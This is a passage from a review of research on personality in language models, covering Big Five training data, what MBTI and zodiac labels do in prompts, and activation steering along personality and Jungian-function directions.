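In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) started from real people's writing. They object to prompts such as "You are the life of the party" because language models don't go to parties, and because the wording often comes from the same questionnaires researchers then use to test the model.

The researchers trained models on 846,304 Facebook posts by people with Big Five scores, so that the models would write like people high or low in each trait. They then combined such a model with an ordinary one by adding the two models' scores for each possible next word. The combined system wrote replies to 10,000 everyday situations at the high and low levels of each of the five traits, producing 100,000 short dialogues. A separate program identified the intended trait level in about 80% of a sample of the generated posts, compared with 59% when GPT-4o mini wrote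 the posts from a prompt. Guessing would give 50%.

Li and colleagues trained two Llama 3 models on the dialogues, using both DPO, with the opposite trait level as the rejected answer, and supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate only the chosen answer. They report that both methods beat prompting on Big Five questionnaires. The table shows the average gap between models meant to be high and low in a trait, on a scale from 1 to 5, so the largest possible gap is 4.

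| Model and questionnaire | Prompt only | Fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 44 questions | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, 120 questions | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, 44 questions | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, 120 questions | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The advantage is small, and on one questionnaire the smaller model shows none. The trained models were also still told in their instructions which trait to show and at what level, so the comparison is between prompting alone and training plus prompting. The result therefore doesn't conflict with SPACE, where training without a prompt changed questionnaire scores less than a prompt did. Training on the dialogues also brought the relations between a model's traits closer to those found in people, especially after fine-tuning.

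Li and colleagues did not test whether the traits survived an opposing prompt, so little can be inferred from their results about persistence. However, the training method made a large difference to maths scores. Llama 3 70B scored 59.8% on maths problems with no training or persona. As a highly neurotic character, it scored 59.4% after fine-tuning and 22.1% after DPO, although both methods used the same dialogues. With only a prompt, it scored 29.1%. Li and colleagues compare the harm from neuroticism to the way anxiety interferes with people's reasoning, but the fine-tuned model was supposed to be just as neurotic and its score barely fell.

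## Why would a poor description of people have regular effects on a model?

A language model learns from text, so a label can have regular effects on it as long as writers use the label consistently, even if the label isn't true of anyone. For example, models reliably describe unicorns as having one horn because writers usually describe them that way.

A label such as "ISFP" could work in at least three ways, possibly all at once.

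A personality label may be shorthand for ordinary adjectives. A model given "ISFP" would then answer as if the prompt had contained the words "introverted, practical, warm and flexible".

Naming a Myers-Briggs type in a prompt may call up a stereotype. People have written a great deal about the types online, in profiles, jokes and lists of suitable careers, and this writing adds associations that the letters don't imply. ISFPs have a reputation as artists, for example, but none of the four letters is about art.

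Or a Myers-Briggs type may reflect real traits. Some people give their type in a forum profile and then write hundreds of posts. If introverts and extraverts write differently, a model trained on enough of these posts could learn how self-described ISFPs actually write.

For a label to have regular effects on a model as shorthand or a stereotype, writers only need to agree on what it means. The real-trait explanation also requires the label to be partly true of people, which is plausible for the MBTI but not for star signs.

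### Experiments that would tell them apart

Four kinds of prompt would help. In the last one, "VORN" is an invented type.

| Prompt | Example | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Label without description | "You are an ISFP." | Whether the letters do more than plain adjectives |
| Description without label | "You are quiet, practical, warm and flexible." | How much of the effect needs no typology |
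| Label with the wrong description | "You are an ISFP. You are loud, theoretical, blunt and orderly." | Whether the label still has an effect when the description contradicts it |
| Invented label | "You are a VORN. VORNs are quiet, practical, warm and flexible." | Whether any name would do as well |

If the label is shorthand, the first two prompts should have the same effect. If it calls up a stereotype, the bare label should also produce things that the adjectives don't imply, such as an interest in painting. The invented label gives the fairest estimate of what the real one contributes, because both prompts then contain a type name and the same description:

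label effect = score(ISFP + description) − score(VORN + description)

A result near zero would mean that the letters add nothing once the model has the description.

Researchers have run the first two experiments, but in separate studies. Wang and colleagues' simple prompt worked without a description, and Besta and colleagues' profiles worked without the label. The studies used different models and questionnaires, so their results can't be compared directly.

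La Cava and Tagarelli, Liu and colleagues, and *When Personality Meets Quantization* all put the label and the description in the same prompt. None of their main experiments included deliberately wrong descriptions or invented types.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tests whether models reproduce famous findings from psychology, such as people's tendency to conform to a group. Half of the prompts name the experiment, and half present the same task as a routine exercise. The researchers also replaced the familiar material with invented equivalents, including nonsense group names assigned by coin toss. They tested all 12 combinations of these two changes and three personas (agreeable, disagreeable and none), using 20 random seeds for each. A similar experiment on types could test every combination of a real, invented or missing label with a matching, opposite or missing description.

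Even this design couldn't show whether a label picks out real traits, because a stereotype and the truth often predict the same answer. A test has to use a case where they differ, as in Zakazov and colleagues' electric-shock experiment, where the behavior of "agreeable" models matched the everyday meaning of the word rather than the human results. An equivalent test of "ISFP" would need a task on which real ISFPs behave differently from the stereotype.

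A bare star sign would be a cleaner test, since there is almost no real difference between people of different signs. If "Answer as a Scorpio" regularly made a model more secretive than "Answer as a Libra", real traits would not explain the effect. Yılmaz's zodiac agents can't provide this evidence because their prompts spelled out the traits.

### What models associate with the types

The mistakes in Wang and colleagues' test suggest that models draw on a stereotype of each type rather than just translating its letters. If they only translated the letters, the S should have had about the same effect in all eight sensing types, but it usually failed for ISFPs.

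Researchers' own prompts also include traits that the letters don't stand for. *Cognitive Alignment in Personality Reasoning* (2025) has a language model rewrite texts in the style of each type, and describes the INFP style as "gentle, emotionally expressive, idealistic, and introspective". "Introspective" fits the I, but no letter means "gentle". The researchers also used GPT-4o mini to guess people's types from their writing, partly by comparing it with typical examples. The model recognised INFPs, ENFPs and ISTPs well, but often confused ENTPs with ENTJs and INFJs with INTPs. The researchers conclude that it recognises typical expressions of a type and struggles with borderline cases, as a system that relied on stereotypes would.

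Asking a model about a group is a more direct way to study these associations than telling it to play a member of that group. *Can ChatGPT Assess Human Personalities?* (2023) asked ChatGPT MBTI questions about groups including men, women, accountants, artists and mathematicians. ChatGPT sometimes declined to generalise, for instance about whether people struggle with deadlines. Researchers could ask newer models the same questions about "ISFPs" and "VORNs" and compare the answers with survey results from real ISFPs.

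All of the failures in Wang and colleagues' test involved sensing–intuition or judging–perceiving. If labels worked by picking out real traits, thinking–feeling might be expected to have the weakest effect in models, because in people it has the weakest link to a Big Five trait of the four scales. One possible reason for the difference is that "thinking" and "feeling" mean roughly the same in MBTI theory as in everyday English, while "judging" and "perceiving" do not. The pattern fits an explanation based on words better than one based on people, although the evidence is indirect.

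Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, found a similar pattern inside Llama 2 13B. They ran the model on a few hundred to a few thousand example answers for each type and recorded which parts were most active. Without any training, they then kept the parameters that mattered most for that type and set the others to zero. The remaining parameters differed most between introversion and extraversion (1.34%) and between feeling and thinking (1.08%), compared with about 0.75% for each of the other two pairs.

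However, the method failed to separate ISTJ from ESTJ, which differ only in the introversion–extraversion letter, supposedly the easiest to distinguish. Ye and colleagues point out that the model's internal activity for those two types was almost identical, with a similarity of 0.96 to 0.97 out of 1, but they give no figure for a pair that the method did separate. ChatGPT wrote the example answers, which came from the Machine Mindset project, so the experiment shows at most how Llama represents ChatGPT's idea of each type.

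### How activation steering works

Activation steering changes a model's internal activity directly. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a direction for a trait, researchers usually collect text that expresses the trait and text that doesn't, and subtract the average activity for one from the average for the other:

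u = average activity (high in the trait) − average activity (low in the trait)

They then add some of this direction to the model's activity while it writes:

A′ = A + λ × ‖A‖ × u / ‖u‖

Here A is the original activity, A′ is the steered activity, ‖ ‖ means the length of an arrow, and λ is the strength. Dividing u by its length leaves only its direction, so λ = 0.2 adds an arrow one-fifth as long as A. For example, if A is (3, 4), which has length 5, and u points straight up, then λ = 0.2 adds (0, 1), and A′ is (3, 5). A negative λ steers away from the trait.

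Steering can test whether a model represents a concept, such as a personality trait, without mentioning it in the prompt.

### Directions for Jung's eight functions

Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, applied this method to the eight functions as follows:

1. Llama 3.1 70B wrote short self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters, such as King Claudius and Aladdin, guided by traits that human raters had given them.
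2. Each of the three models in the experiment played every character and filled in a questionnaire, which gave the character a score from 0 to 100 on each function.
3. For each function, the researchers took the ten highest and ten lowest scorers. The model answered five open questions as each of these characters, such as how they make a major decision, and the researchers subtracted the average activity of the low scorers from that of the high scorers.
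4. They added the resulting direction to the model without any character and gave it the questionnaire again.

Neither the prompts nor the questionnaire told the models that the test was about Jung. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's scores without steering and its lowest and highest average scores with steering.

| Function | Unsteered | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraverted feeling | 81.6 | 39.7 | 92.4 |
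| Introverted feeling | 89.5 | 69.1 | 91.2 |
| Extraverted intuition | 85.6 | 47.7 | 95.9 |
| Introverted intuition | 88.7 | 70.6 | 89.6 |
| Extraverted sensing | 80.5 | 51.7 | 89.0 |
| Introverted sensing | 74.7 | 33.7 | 85.4 |
| Extraverted thinking | 78.2 | 69.8 | 81.5 |
| Introverted thinking | 87.9 | 73.2 | 91.8 |

Steering changed extraverted feeling by more than 50 points but extraverted thinking by only about 12. In Qwen3 8B, however, extraverted thinking was the easiest of the eight functions to change, so the difference isn't a fixed property of the functions.

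The unsteered scores don't look like a type. In type theory some functions lead and others stay weak, but Llama scored about 75 to 90 on all eight. A general tendency to agree with the statements would produce something similar. If P is the average rating, from 1 to 5, of the statements that count towards a function and N the average of those that count against it, the score is

100 × (0.7P + 0.3(6 − N) − 1) / 4

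A model that strongly agreed with everything would score 70 on every function. To reach 75 to 90, Llama must have agreed less with the statements that count against a function. Many of these are unflattering, such as one about becoming coldly critical under stress. A model that strongly agreed with every favourable statement and was neutral about every unfavourable one would score 85. The pattern therefore looks more like a chatbot presenting itself well than like any of the 16 types.

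Under the same formula, a model that strongly disagreed with everything would score 30, so a steering direction that only made the model more or less inclined to agree could change any function's score by 40 points. In their main results, Zai and colleagues report only the score of the function they steered. If the other seven scores fell by as much, the direction would not be specific to that function.

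Steering mostly lowered the scores. No function's score rose more than 10.8 points above its unsteered level on any of the three models, partly because the scores started so high. Llama's best score for introverted intuition came from steering slightly away from it, but that score was only 0.9 points above the unsteered one, so the difference may be noise.

### Can single directions be combined?

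In type theory, an INTP leads with introverted thinking, supported by extraverted intuition. Zai and colleagues found a direction for this pair by choosing the characters with the highest and lowest combined scores. Steering Llama with this direction changed both functions together.

For 12 such pairs, they then tested how well the two single directions could reproduce the joint one. They looked for the weights w₁ and w₂ that made the remainder

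r = u₁₂ − w₁u₁ − w₂u₂

as short as possible, where u₁₂ is the joint direction, scaled to length 1. A remainder of 0 would mean a perfect reconstruction, and two random directions would leave a remainder of about 1.

| Model | Average remainder, matching functions | Average remainder, unrelated functions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.19 | 0.38 |

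The squared length of the remainder is the share that the single directions do not capture. For Llama, this share averages about 16%, compared with about 60% for unrelated functions. Zai and colleagues conclude that the single directions capture part, but not all, of a combination's structure.

The missing part may come from the choice of characters rather than from anything psychological. Each direction depends on only 20 characters, and a different 20 would give a somewhat different direction for the same function. Extracting each direction twice from separate sets of characters would show how much of the missing part comes from this choice. Characters with a high combined score also tend to score highly on each function separately, so the same characters may appear in the combined set and the single-function sets, which would make a good fit less surprising.

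Even directions for unrelated functions reproduced some of the joint direction, so all eight probably share a component, possibly a general tendency to agree. On a two-dimensional map of the directions, introverted and extraverted thinking lay close together, as did the two kinds of feeling, and thinking pointed away from feeling. Zai and colleagues relate this to Jung's distinction between judging and perceiving functions, but everyday vocabulary could also explain it, because characters who talk about logic sound alike whether their logic is "introverted" or "extraverted".

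### Steering the Big Five

Results from steering the Big Five and Jung's functions are similarly mixed, although the Big Five should be much easier to steer if directions worked only for well-supported traits. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-question Big Five test as each of 406 fictional characters. They used regression to find the direction in the model's activity that best predicted each trait.

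The directions also separated ordinary adjectives linked to the high and low ends of each trait, although the researchers had not used those adjectives to find the directions. This somewhat supports the shorthand explanation, because it suggests that the model represents a described character and a plain word such as "talkative" in related ways.

To test steering, Frising and Balcells asked the model to choose five statements about itself from a list of ten, half extraverted and half introverted. Steering with the best version of the direction moved the model's choices steadily from one set to the other. But when they added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, steering had no effect. Steering also made little visible difference to open-ended answers.

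Prompts have generally had stronger effects than added directions. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) found this on a Big Five questionnaire, and also found that models started so high on openness that there was little room to raise it. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), style and simple traits responded well to steering, but whole identities did not. An MBTI type is closer to a whole identity than to a simple trait, so the separate letters may be easier to steer than a full type such as "INFP".

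Directions for the Big Five also affect each other. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) steered Llama 3 8B up and down on each trait, and another model rated the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the difference between the ratings for steering up and steering down, which can't exceed 4. For the last column, they first adjusted the five directions to be at right angles to each other.

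| Trait steered | Change in that trait | Largest change in another trait | Largest change in another trait, directions at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
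| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

Making Llama more open lowered its neuroticism by more than it raised its openness. The adjustment barely reduced these side effects, and it made the writing less fluent. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that steering moves the model along a broad social axis, making it a generally nicer or less pleasant character, instead of changing one trait.

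These links are much stronger than the correlations between the five traits in people, so the model's version of the Big Five isn't simply a copy of human personality. Some of the effect could come from the rating model, if it rates speakers as calm just because they are curious and friendly. Either way, a model can turn a scientifically respectable trait into something closer to a stereotype.

### What a steerable direction shows

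A direction that changes a model's answers is good evidence that the model represents something related to the concept, but no evidence that the concept divides people correctly. Finding such a direction takes only two sets of text that differ in a regular way, and novelists could write these for Scorpios and Libras.

Persona vectors show that a trait can have regular effects on a model without being a good way to classify people. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) developed a way to turn a written description of almost any trait into a direction in a model's internal activity. The model answers questions under one instruction to show the trait and another to avoid it, and the vector is the difference in activity between the two. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried this with 53 traits on two open models. The traits included the Big Five, sarcasm,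 hyperbole and a therapist's tendency to reassure too early. Steering had some of its largest effects on hyperbole, but this is not evidence that people divide into hyperbolic and non-hyperbolic types.

Zeng and colleagues call a trait "natural" if a model already scores at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering adds no more than 10 points. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. By the same cutoffs, five of the eight Jungian functions would be natural in Zai and colleagues' Llama, and the other three would miss by less than a point. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, since one comes from a judge and the other from a questionnaire, but both suggest that steering adds little to qualities a chatbot already displays.

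A model may represent a concept even if researchers fail to find a direction for it. One of Zeng and colleagues' models, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write the "evil" examples they needed, so the usual method produced no vector. A vector from a retrained version of the model still brought out the trait. Even when a direction works, the model may have other ways to produce the trait. In *The Steerable Self*, a study of the Big Five in small Llama models, adding a direction worked most consistently, while removing it from the model's activity was unreliable.

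Researchers could use these directions to test the three explanations more directly. They could give a model the bare label "ISFP", measure how far its activity moves along the directions for warmth, practicality and artistic interest, and repeat the measurement with plain adjectives and with "VORN". If "ISFP" moved the model towards artistic interest and the adjectives did not, that would be strong evidence for a stereotype.

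Steering also works by degrees, which suits a trait better than a type. A researcher can add a little extraverted feeling or a lot, and the model has no natural point where it becomes a different kind of character. Even if the model did jump sharply between two characters, that would show only how it organises what people have written, not whether people come in types.
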